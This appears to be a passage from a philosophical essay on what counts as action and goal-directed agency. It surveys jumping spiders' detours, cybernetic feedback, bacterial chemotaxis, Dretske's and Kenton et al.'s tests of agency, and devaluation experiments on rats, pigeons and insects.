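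Buehler thinks nobody yet knows whether sharks and spiders have an executive system, and he does not claim that all agents do. For agents in general, he conjectures only that some central structure, which need not be psychological, must coordinate the creature's different capacities. This weaker condition can cover simple animals, but it is much less informative. An airliner's flight computer also coordinates several subsystems, so one would need a further reason to deny that the airliner is guiding its own flight.

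Shepherd approaches the question through control, which comes in degrees. He imagines a bad batter called Frankie who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. Frankie intended to hit one, but he had little control over whether he did, because he would have missed if the pitch had been slightly faster or lower. On his account, an agent has control to the extent that she can carry out a plan repeatedly, even when conditions vary.

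Shepherd uses this idea to explain what goes wrong in deviant cases. Roughly, a plan causes behaviour non-deviantly if, across similar circumstances, the agent normally matches the plan about as well as she does on this occasion, and the causal route the plan takes on this occasion leads to that degree of success often enough. The climber presumably fails this test. Nerves might loosen his grip a little, tighten it or make his whole body shake, and they produce the result he wanted only by luck.

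A climber whose nerves always made him drop whatever he wanted to drop would be a harder case. Shepherd could reply that this climber still could not follow a plan to let the rope out slowly or release it on a signal. But if his plan were simply to make the man on his rope fall, his nerves would reliably bring that about, and it would still be odd to say that he let go. So reliability may be only part of control.

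### How jumping spiders plan a detour

Frankfurt assumed that spiders lack the faculties people use when they deliberate. Since then, biologists have found that some spiders do surprisingly well at tasks that seem to require planning. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders and often approach them by roundabout routes.

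In one experiment, each spider began on top of a tower, from which it could see one box of lures made from dead spiders and another of leaf pieces. The boxes were too far away to reach by jumping, and the apparatus was surrounded by water, which *Portia* avoids. To reach the lures, a spider had to climb down, walk away from them, and find the start of the correct raised walkway. The experimenters removed the lures once the spider had left the tower, so it could no longer steer by looking at them. The spiders were untrained, and each was tested only once. Of the 266 that chose a walkway, 251 (about 94 per cent) chose the correct one. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports that in tests with this kind of apparatus, all fifteen species of spider-eating jumping spiders chose correctly significantly more often than not.

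Other experiments indicate what the spiders remember. In one described by Cross and colleagues, a shutter hid a lure from a spider for 90 seconds. Spiders were less likely to attack if the shutter rose on prey of a different species or colour, but turning the same prey to face another way made no clear difference. In another experiment, spiders were less inclined to finish a detour if one prey item had become two, or two had become three, while the prey was out of sight. A change from three to four or six had no significant effect. The delay could last up to 21 minutes. So the spiders seem to remember something about the kind of prey they saw and roughly how many there were. A spider's brain probably has only tens of thousands of neurons, compared with about 85 billion in a human brain.

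These results are hard to explain unless *Portia* represents the prey it is trying to reach, but they are weaker evidence that it represents its own walking as the means. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees* notes that the spiders seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they climbed down. A spider could pick out this spot from the tower and then head for it without any idea of itself as making a detour.

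A clever approach is not always evidence of planning. *Portia labiata* usually approaches spitting spiders, which are dangerous from the front, from behind. But it takes the direct route if the prey is a female carrying eggs in her mouth, who cannot spit until she drops them. The philosophy lecture *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* denies that this shows planning, and natural selection could have given the spider a fixed response to females with eggs. The tower experiment is better evidence of planning, because the spiders had never seen the apparatus.

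The lecture uses the research to pose a dilemma for Frankfurt. If spiders have intentions, his third premise is false. If they do not, some other kind of representation guides them, and the contrast between acting and being moved may not be the same in spiders as in people. One possible reply is that both spiders and people act when a representation of a goal guides their movement, and that human intentions are a sophisticated kind of goal representation. This would preserve Frankfurt's conclusion that intention is not the mark of action, but it would make representing an outcome part of the mark.

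Frankfurt could also choose a different animal. *Portia* is an unusual spider, and its detours do not show that a common house spider plans anything. To show that guidance does not require representation, he would need a creature that clearly acts and clearly represents nothing. A single-celled organism might qualify, since Tyler Burge has argued that even some of these act.

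## Purposive behaviour in systems that represent nothing

People describe even things simpler than single-celled organisms as acting. They say that oxygen rusts iron, and they call some chemicals cleaning agents. *Agents and their Actions* takes this way of talking literally. Alvarez and Hyman hold that an agent is anything that exercises a power to cause events of some kind, so acid is an agent when it dissolves a lump of zinc. Richard Taylor had denied this because he thought it never makes sense to say that it is up to the acid whether the zinc dissolves. Alvarez and Hyman reply that this shows only that the acid cannot choose whether to exercise its power. In their view, the man who drops the zinc into the acid is a special kind of agent because he can choose, and for a reason, but he is not the only genuine kind.

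This sense of "agent" cannot explain why a swallow seems to act more fully than the air under its wings. Acid does not head for zinc, and if grease covers the metal, the acid does nothing to get round the grease. A physical process comes closer to agency if it keeps tending towards an outcome when something gets in the way.

### The homing torpedo

Some machines behave purposively. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to explain what distinguishes them from other machines in a paper that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

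Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal. They define a goal as an end state that puts the thing in "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A clock is made for a purpose, but it is not purposeful in this sense because its movement does not head for any end state. A gun is not purposeful either, because one can fire it at random. But a torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in itself.

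Like an autopilot holding a heading, the torpedo works by negative feedback. It uses signals from the target to measure how far off course it is, and the error controls the correction. When such a device overcorrects, it can swing more and more widely from side to side and miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that when a patient with damage to the cerebellum carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings in a very similar way, more widely the closer it gets, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement.

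The comparison supports the claim that people use feedback to carry out their purposes, but not the claim that having a purpose consists only in using feedback. The same paper holds that someone who decides to take a drink selects a purpose, not a set of muscle contractions. The patient has selected his purpose before his hand begins to shake, whereas nothing in the torpedo selected the ship as its target.

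In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Taylor attacks the definitions as too broad. He points out that the paper he is criticising defines behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, so a perfectly still object exhibits behaviour if other things move around it. He also takes "correlation" in its ordinary sense, as some mutual relation between two things. On that reading, a clockwork car that hits a skirting board and stops there has reached a goal.

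Requiring feedback would exclude the car, but the 1943 paper also counts as purposeful some movements that receive no signals from the goal once they are under way, such as a snake's strike at a frog. In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. Taylor held that purposes involve desires and beliefs, though he used "belief" broadly enough to cover a man who sits down without thinking about whether the chair will hold him.

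### A marble in a bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel described two marks of goal-directed systems. A system's behaviour is *plastic* if it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if the system compensates, within limits, for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both marks with the concentration of water in a mammal's blood, which stays close to 90 per cent. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it.

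A marble in a bowl has both marks too. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if someone nudges it. Yet hardly anyone thinks that the marble has a goal. Nagel accepted that the marks apply to almost every process that restores an equilibrium, so he looked for a further condition. Bedau goes through several candidates:

- At least two independent variables must govern the system. This excludes the marble, but not a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band and changes length with the temperature.
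- At least two independent forces must restore the goal state. This excludes the rubber pendulum, but not a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet.
- The restoring forces must balance the disturbances because of how the system is built, and not just because of the laws of nature. But a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl partly because of how the bowl is built, and it will no longer do so if someone smashes the bowl.

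Nagel thought that a system's organisation makes it goal-directed. Lee and McShea report in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* that he considered a homing torpedo goal-directed, but not a ball in a bowl, because several of the torpedo's parts interact to bring it back on course. The torpedo is more complex than the ball, but Bedau's pendulums show that added complexity does not by itself produce a goal. He thinks accounts like Nagel's fail because they try to define goals without mentioning value. Keeping its blood at the right concentration is good for an animal, but it is hard to see how reaching the bottom of the bowl could be good for the ball, or hitting a ship good for the torpedo.

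Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues, as mid-century critics of cybernetics did, that a goal must belong to some agent, and that the torpedo's purpose comes from the people who built and fired it. An organism, by contrast, grows, repairs itself and reproduces through its own activity. If this is what distinguishes organisms from torpedoes, a very simple organism might have goals of its own without representing them.

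### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards sugars and amino acids, a behaviour called chemotaxis. It is only about two thousandths of a millimetre long, and it finds its way by comparing concentrations at different times, not at its two ends:

1. The cell swims. Its motors turn its flagella, which are long thin filaments, anticlockwise. The filaments form a bundle and push the cell forwards in a fairly straight line for about a second.
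2. It tumbles. One or more motors reverse, the bundle comes apart, and after about a tenth of a second the cell sets off again in a more or less random direction.
3. Receptors on its surface bind the food chemical. The more they bind, the less the cell makes of a signal that causes the motors to reverse.
4. Enzymes slowly adjust the receptors until the signal returns to its usual level. Because the adjustment lags by a few seconds, it amounts to a record of the recent past, and the signal depends on how the present concentration compares with that record.
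5. If the concentration has risen, the next tumble comes later. A cell that happens to be swimming towards food therefore keeps going for longer, and over many swims it drifts in the right direction.

In 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated the comparison over time in the related bacterium *Salmonella*. They suddenly mixed the cells into a solution with a higher but uniform concentration of an attractant. The cells stopped tumbling and swam smoothly for a while, as if they were getting closer to food, although no direction was better than any other.

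On the broad reading of "representation", the cells had an inaccurate state that registered a rise in concentration and led them to swim as though they were approaching something. Even on this reading, the state represents a change in concentration, not the food or its location. Nothing known in the cell represents the result of its swimming, yet the swimming is plastic and persistent. If the bacterium acts, acting does not require representing the outcome.

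In "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009), Tyler Burge argues that agency is older than representation. On his view, an organism acts when the whole organism behaves in a coordinated way that comes from its central behavioural capacities. His examples include a paramecium that swims by beating its cilia. Digestion is useful to the paramecium but is not something the whole organism does. By the same standard, a bacterium's swimming is a good candidate for action, since its receptors and motors work together to move the entire cell. Burge sees no need to attribute representation to such organisms, because one can explain their behaviour by what they sense and what their responses are for.

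It is hard to say what makes a capacity central. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, considers whether the nucleus or the central nervous system could unify the behaviour, but a paramecium has no nervous system and a bacterium has neither. Pollon concludes that Burge's account is trivial because no evidence could refute it. He proposes instead that the simplest agents move towards the best place overall, given several features of their surroundings that often conflict. This is easier to test. In 1974 Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed *E. coli* to an attractant and a repellent together, and found that its response depended on their relative strengths. That is some evidence of coordination across the whole cell, but resolving a conflict may not be enough for agency, since a balance with weights in both pans does so too.

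In "Defining Agency" (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for minimal agency. A system must maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings (individuality), be the source of its activity and not merely undergo it (asymmetry), and regulate that activity by a standard it can meet or fail to meet (normativity). A bacterium meets all three conditions because it rebuilds itself from the food it takes in, powers its own motors, and changes its swimming in ways that help to keep it alive. A torpedo fails the first condition because its steering does nothing to maintain it, and hitting its target destroys it.

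Whether a bacterium meets the third condition depends on what regulation involves. In 1969 Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food, and that mutants unable to digest a sugar still swim towards it. So the receptors that govern this behaviour respond to the chemical, not to whether it benefits the cell. *E. coli* also responds to changes in its own energy supply, which comes closer to regulating itself by what it needs. But for most of its chemotaxis, the standard of staying alive is a better explanation of why the mechanism evolved than of what a particular cell is doing.

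In the later paper *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama set stricter conditions for genuinely goal-directed behaviour. The creature must start an action in relation to the goal, adjust it along the way, and end it appropriately, for instance by registering success and moving on. The bacterium adjusts its swimming, but it is harder to identify a point at which it registers that it has reached the food. Its receptors adapt when it gets there, and it goes on swimming and tumbling as before.

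In "Natural Agency" (2017), Fermín Fulda agrees that bacteria are agents but denies that this makes them thinkers. He rejects the assumption that behaviour must be either blind mechanism or the product of cognition. On his ecological account, an agent pursues goals by responding to affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that its surroundings present to a creature with its abilities and needs. We find out whether something is an agent from the pattern of its behaviour in its environment, not by looking for representations inside it.

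Nahas builds on the ecological approach but warns that it may not adequately specify when it applies. The marble illustrates the problem because, seen from outside, it tends to reach a certain state and return to it. Fulda can answer that a bacterium has a repertoire of responses and the marble has only one, but *E. coli* does little more than swim and tumble. Barandiaran and his colleagues have the advantage here because they explain what gives a living cell a stake in the result.

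### Dretske's thermostats, plants and birds

Fred Dretske would not have accepted any of these grounds for calling a bacterium an agent. In "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), he holds that behaviour is an individual's own, in the sense that matters for agency, only if the meaning an internal state has *for that individual* explains the behaviour. He thinks an internal state can acquire this kind of meaning only when the individual learns.

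A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and, once it has bent far enough, closes a circuit that switches on the furnace. The bend indicates that the room is cold. That meaning explains why an engineer put the strip there, but the strip closes the circuit because of its shape. The thermostat's state has only a derived meaning, which people gave it.

Dretske groups plants with the thermostat, even though plants have no designer. An example he had used in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is the scarlet gilia, a wildflower that produces paler flowers in the middle of summer. The hummingbirds that pollinate it leave at about that time, and the remaining pollinators, hawkmoths, prefer pale flowers. Some internal state of the plant presumably registers the season, and natural selection favoured plants in which that state caused the change of colour. For Dretske, this explains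 why there are now many such plants, but not why a particular plant works as it does. Similarly, an orchestra's auditions explain why all its members can read music, but not how any one of them learned to.

Suppose a bird eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, gets sick, and learns to avoid butterflies that look like it. The next day it leaves a viceroy alone because the two look much the same. The state in the bird that registers this appearance used to cause pecking and now causes avoidance. It acquired this new role because it indicated the kind of butterfly that had made the bird sick. So what the state means explains why the bird behaves as it does, and nobody else gave it that meaning. The bird can also be mistaken, as it is if the viceroy is harmless.

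On Dretske's view, the bacterium belongs with the wildflower. Its receptors adapt within seconds, but this never changes what a rise in sugar leads it to do. The philosopher Karen Neander has argued roughly that natural selection does help to explain how individuals work, because it accumulates many small changes that would rarely have come together otherwise. If she is right, Dretske's line between the plant and the bird is less sharp than he supposed.

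The requirement of learning also excludes much that looks like action. A newborn foal struggling to its feet has not yet learned what standing up will bring. The jumping spiders that worked out a detour from the top of a tower had no training on the apparatus, and much of their skill may be innate. Dretske could say that such animals behave, but not yet for reasons of their own. That is a defensible use of "reasons", but his theory then covers only one important kind of agency, not everything a whole creature does.

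### The causal test in *Discovering Agents*

If learning matters because it makes behaviour depend on its results, one could look for that dependence directly. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy (its rule for what to do in which circumstances) if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails this test because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm passes because it would set a different price if it found out that its customers had become less willing to pay.

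Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, it can get the cheese by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675) or by slipping when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its chances are therefore 0.70 if it heads right and 0.30 if it heads left. An experimenter then changes the odds and lets the mouse find out:

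| Chance of going the way it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left in the second case, because the cheese has probably moved. It will also switch in the third, where the ice is so slippery that heading left is the best way to end up on the right. In a further experiment, the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only for the sake of the cheese.

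The test gives a better result for the marble than Nagel's conditions did. The marble rolls differently in a bowl of a different shape, but only because the new surface pushes it differently. The results of its reaching the bottom have no effect on how it rolls.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 degrees switches on the heater, and the room warms up. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler on the same switch, the thermostat would turn on the cooler and keep it running as the room got colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, because it does not adapt. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have made a thermostat that switched on when the room was too *warm*. The thermostat together with the process that created it would therefore have adapted, and they count that larger system as an agent. Similarly, they count the process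 of training a computer program with rewards as an agent, but generally not the finished program, which has stopped learning.

Including the designers adds people who have the room's temperature in mind, much as Aquinas needed an archer to explain the arrow. But a creation process need not involve anyone. If sugar became poisonous to *E. coli*, each cell would presumably keep swimming towards it, but over many generations the cells that swam away would leave more descendants. The bacterium fails the test by itself but might pass it together with natural selection, even though selection represents nothing. Few people would say that a lineage of bacteria does anything. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the model includes, so the test can identify goal-directed influence without showing whose action it is.

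Dretske's account and the test give the same verdict on the thermostat, but they can give different verdicts on the bird. Suppose that an injury after its encounter with the monarch leaves the bird unable to learn. It still avoids similar butterflies because of what it learned before, so for Dretske the avoidance is still its own. But it would keep avoiding them even if they all became harmless, so it fails the test because it no longer adapts. Dretske's verdict seems better, because an animal does not stop acting when it stops adapting.

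The philosopher Matthew Tugby (2024) argues more generally that definitions of goals in terms of what a system would do if things were different are hard to state without counterexamples, circularity or triviality. Kenton and colleagues risk circularity when they require that the mouse be *aware* of the change, since awareness seems to be the kind of representation that a purely causal test was supposed to do without. They explain that the mouse could become aware of the change by learning over repeated trials. But a mouse might learn that the cheese is now on the left, or it might just become more likely to go left each time doing so leads to cheese, without anything in it representing the cheese. Both mice would pass the test, but only the first would represent what its movement brings about.

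## Experiments on whether animals represent what their acts bring about

An experimenter could test whether a mouse that turns left towards some cheese represents the cheese by letting it eat the same cheese somewhere else and then making it ill. If the mouse represents the cheese, it should now turn left less often. If past rewards have only strengthened a tendency to turn left, becoming ill elsewhere should make no difference.

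Anthony Dickinson's laboratory in Cambridge had published tests of this kind by 1981, and the argument about what they show came later. In the 1980s the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the ethologist Donald Griffin encouraged scientists to speak more freely about what animals believe and want. *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology* (Heyes, 1987) compared their arguments. *Intentionality* (Allen, 2001) reports Heyes's complaint that Dennett had given experimenters too little to do.

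Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson then proposed two criteria for intentional action in "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990). The belief criterion requires a behaviour to depend on a belief that it causes a certain outcome, and the desire criterion requires it to depend on a desire for that outcome. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they add that the belief and the desire must interact rationally. Davidson explained Larry's trip to the barber with a similar pair of states, but Larry can say why he went. Since a rat cannot, the experimenter has to change what it wants or believes and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

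*The three principles of action* describes the two usual ways to test whether a rat presses a lever for food or out of habit. The experimenter can make the food worthless to the rat, or make pressing the lever stop the food from coming. A rat that presses for the food should stop in either case, whereas a rat that presses out of habit will carry on.

### Making the food worthless

The first method is called outcome devaluation. In its classic form it has three steps:

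1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats some of the pellets, and the experimenter injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After this has happened a few times, the rat eats fewer pellets.
3. The rat goes back to the lever. It can press as often as it likes, but no pellets come.

The last step is essential because, if the lever still delivered pellets, the rat could learn that pressing now led to something nasty. It might then stop for that reason, even if it had never had the pellets in mind when it pressed. Without pellets, it can press less only by combining two things it learned separately, namely that pressing brought pellets and that pellets are bad.

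Any rat will gradually stop pressing if no food comes, so the experimenter has to compare the rat's pressing with that of a control group. If the rat presses less than the controls, its pressing depended on a representation of the pellets. If it presses just as much, the lever may be triggering a habit, but the rat may also not dislike the pellets enough to press less, or may not yet have registered that it dislikes them.

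Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food, one for pressing a lever and the other regardless of what they did. They then used illness to make half of the rats averse to the food they had worked for and the other half averse to the free food. When the lever no longer delivered food, the rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed it less than the others. A further test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were equally strong. Illness by itself cannot explain the result, because all the rats had been ill. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which the two foods alternated strictly within each session, so that the rats met both in the same place and at the same times.

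The effect depends on how much practice the rats have had. In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had earned 100 pellets in training, but not if they had earned 500. The well-practised rats had also developed an aversion to the pellets, but it no longer affected their pressing. So a rat can press the lever with the food in mind early in training, and later make the same movement without thinking of the food. William James's absent-minded man, who began changing for dinner but undressed and got into bed, may have been in a similar state.

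Experimenters can also make a food less attractive by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice earned one flavour of a liquid food by pressing a lever and received another flavour elsewhere. Before each test they could feed for 45 minutes on one of the two flavours. Mice with limited training pressed significantly less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other. Each mouse was tested with both flavours, so differences between individuals cannot explain the result.

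Psychologists have found it difficult to turn people's actions into habits in this way. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that after three days of pressing buttons for snacks, people went on pressing for a snack they had just eaten too much of, while people with one day's practice pressed less. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported that all five of their attempts to produce habits by longer training had failed. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain*, people still responded on about 10 per cent of trials in which the outcome had lost its value. They also made mistakes on about 7 per cent of trials in which the outcome was still valuable, so habit can account for only a small part of their lapses.

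One reason may be that people in a laboratory have time to think. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* allowed only 600 milliseconds for each choice to limit deliberation. Another reason may be that a few days of button-pressing is far less practice than years of driving home from work. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn of the opposite error. If people still want the outcome a little, they will keep responding for it, and the experimenter may mistake their actions for habits.

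### How a rat learns what it wants

A rat made ill after consuming a food may not press a lever for it any less until it has tasted the food again. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a 1991 experiment by Bernard Balleine and Dickinson in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session. The experimenters made some rats ill immediately afterwards and others only after a delay, when they would be less likely to connect the illness with the drink. Some rats were then allowed to taste the sugar water again, away from the lever. In the final test, illness reduced pressing only in rats that had tasted the drink since becoming ill. Similarly, a person might order a dish that once made her sick and realise only at the first mouthful that she can't stand it any more.

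The same is true of hunger and thirst. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, report that when Balleine trained rats to press for a new food while they were full, hunger later made them press more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. Rats that had learned to press while hungry slowed down when full only if they had already eaten the food while full.

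Lopez and Paredes-Olay studied the effect of thirst on lever pressing in 28 rats, divided into four groups of seven. All learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink while they had plenty of water. Half had tried the drink when thirsty, and half only when they were not. Half of each set were then thirsty during a test in which the lever delivered nothing. The rats that were thirsty in the test and had tried the drink when thirsty pressed more than the other three groups. Thirsty rats without that experience pressed no more than rats that were not thirsty. Once the lever delivered the drink again, both thirsty groups pressed at a high rate, so the drink was rewarding to both.

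In a second experiment, rats pressed two levers for different drinks. They had tried one drink when thirsty and the other when not thirsty. When they became thirsty, they favoured the lever that had delivered the drink they had tried when thirsty. General arousal cannot explain this preference, because a rat is equally thirsty at both levers.

Dickinson and Balleine call this process incentive learning. In *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994), they argue that a need such as hunger affects how much an animal values the outcome of an act only after the animal has learned the value by experiencing the outcome while it has that need. What it has learned can therefore be out of date. A rat that has been ill but hasn't tasted the sugar water since will work for a drink it would refuse after one taste. The state behind its pressing is inaccurate about the drink's value, and that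 taste can correct it.

Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that simple associations cannot explain why a rat that dislikes sugar water, but has not tasted it again, keeps pressing the lever that delivered it, since the rat now associates the lever with something it dislikes. But a rat with a fixed habit would keep pressing too. Comparing these rats with rats that have tasted the drink again provides better evidence. The second group had the same training and never received sugar water they disliked from the lever, yet they pressed less.

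Robert Rescorla found an apparent exception in the early 1990s. His rats earned one food by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. After one of the foods made them ill a single time, they performed the act that had earned it less often, although they had not tasted that food again. Balleine and colleagues attribute this to how close the act was to the food. In many of their own experiments, rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the food. After an illness, the rats pushed the panel less even without a second taste, but they kept pressing the lever. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so the lever press came closer to the food.

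To test this explanation, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to do two acts in sequence for sugar water. Half pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and the other half did the reverse. After illness, the rats did less of the second act but just as much of the first. In another experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first act but had no further effect on the second. So an outcome's value seems to affect behaviour in two ways. The first act depended on what the rats had learned about the drink by tasting it, whereas disgust affected the second directly.

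Butterfill's *Lecture 16* uses this difference to argue against the intention theory. The rat acts when it goes to the place where the food arrives, but he holds that a stimulus and a basic drive cause the movement, without any intention. He concludes that not every action involves an intention. The argument is fairly persuasive against Davidson, but it does not show that the rat acts without representing anything. There was no sugar water in the test, so something in the rat must still have connected that place with the drink that had made it ill.

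### When the act prevents the food

Devaluation shows that a representation of the food affects the pressing, but it does not show how. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) distinguish two kinds of explanation. On one, the thought of a goal calls to mind the act that has brought it about before. On the other, the animal thinks of a possible act, which calls its outcome to mind, and then evaluates the outcome. If the first explanation is right, a rat could press because it wanted sugar, even if it did not represent the fact that pressing produces sugar. The belief criterion therefore needs a separate test.

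An omission schedule withholds food whenever the animal makes a particular response. Wayne Hershberger used a food bowl that moved in the same direction as a chick but twice as fast, so the bowl moved out of reach if the chick ran towards it and caught up if the chick walked away. The chicks kept chasing it. If they had approached because they believed that approaching would get them food, they should have learned to walk away. This suggests that running towards food, which looks like a clear case of acting on a desire and a belief, may not be one.

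Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff replied that the chicks might have kept the belief because they still got the food about 30 per cent of the time. Heyes and Dickinson answered in their 1995 paper with the case of a pigeon. It had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and it pecked at the signal. The food was then withheld whenever the pigeon pecked. After many pecks without food, the pigeon stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

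Getting food without pecking made the pigeon start pecking again. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, pecking without result should have weakened the belief, and getting food without pecking should not have restored it. The simplest explanation is that a signal for food attracts pecks, whatever pecking achieves. This explanation is convincing for the pigeon, but Heyes and Dickinson do not show that the chicks went through the same cycle.

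Neither result shows that chicks or pigeons lack beliefs about what their acts cause. In 1990, Heyes and Dickinson illustrated the cycle with an anecdote about the "amorous adventures" of someone called Tony, in which pursuit fails, withdrawal succeeds, and the success leads to more pursuit. If a human can behave like this, a creature that has such beliefs can still fail to act on them. The tests also examine only particular behaviours, and a pigeon could peck at a signal automatically but do something else for the sake of its result.

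Allen and Bekoff also objected that no experiment can decisively refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, because one can always save the claim by changing some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and give the example of rats switched from hunger to thirst. These rats change how much they press for sugar water only if they have previously drunk it when thirsty, so a researcher who overlooked this could wrongly conclude from unchanged pressing that the pressing was not intentional. But Heyes and Dickinson think scientists must be willing to give up the idea of belief in some cases, since otherwise they will end up attributing beliefs to sunflowers that turn towards the light.

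Allen's later proposal allows this use of the tests. He argues that scientists should compare many animals before they fix a definition of mental representation. Chemists recognised gold by its colour and density long before they understood its atomic structure, and what they learned later changed how they classified it. On this view, the belief and desire criteria can be useful provisional marks without settling what a belief is.

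Allen and Bekoff thought that the tests paid too little attention to an animal's natural way of life, and that an animal could have a representation, such as a bee's map of its surroundings, without passing them. Heyes and Dickinson replied that natural selection makes much behaviour look rational in an animal's usual surroundings, so to find out whether the individual is responding rationally, one has to put it in a situation where its usual response no longer works. This is a good reason for unusual experiments, but they can be too hard. People who try to ride a bicycle with reversed steering usually fall off, even though they know which way to turn the handlebars.

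### Wasps, crickets and bumblebees

The best-known example of an animal that can't adjust its behaviour is a digger wasp, *Sphex*, which stocks its burrow with paralysed crickets. The wasp leaves a cricket at the entrance, goes inside as if to inspect the burrow, and comes back out to drag the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while the wasp is inside, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again. In the popular version, which Dennett helped to spread, the wasp will repeat this as many times as someone moves the cricket.

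Fred Keijzer traced the history of the anecdote in "The *Sphex* story" (2013) and found that the evidence had always been mixed. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first reported the repetition in 1879, moved one wasp's cricket some forty times, and the wasp repeated its routine each time. But wasps from another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. Later studies also found that wasps did not usually repeat the routine endlessly.

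Even the wasp that repeated its routine forty times is weaker evidence than it seems. O'Brien observes that people with compulsions also repeat themselves inflexibly yet remain intentional agents, so what matters is whether a creature can behave flexibly, even if it does not always do so. Checking the burrow on each return may also benefit the wasp. And the experimenters did not change the cricket's value to the wasp, so the experiments do not show whether the wasp represented the cricket as something to store.

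Makoto Mizunami and colleagues came closer to a devaluation test in 2019. They taught crickets to associate an odour with water. After ordinary training, the crickets responded to the odour only when they were thirsty, but after extended training they responded even when they were not, which parallels the result with Adams's rats. However, the water did not depend on anything the crickets did, so the experiment bears on whether they expected water, not whether they knew how to get it. *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* lists a related finding in bumblebees. The bees learned a rule about how two things were related, but after extensive training they switched to repeating choices that had been rewarded and changing those that had not.

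In an experiment published in *Science* in June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues taught bumblebees that a blue artificial flower contained sugar. They then moved the flower to the ceiling of a chamber that was too low for the bees to fly in but slightly too high for them to reach the ceiling from the floor. A bee could reach the flower by rolling a polystyrene ball underneath it and climbing on top. Each bee had one test of up to 15 minutes. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly*, nearly 75 per cent of the bees that had learned about both the flower and the ball succeeded. Some of those that failed drank while hanging from the ceiling, which suggests that they too were after the sugar.

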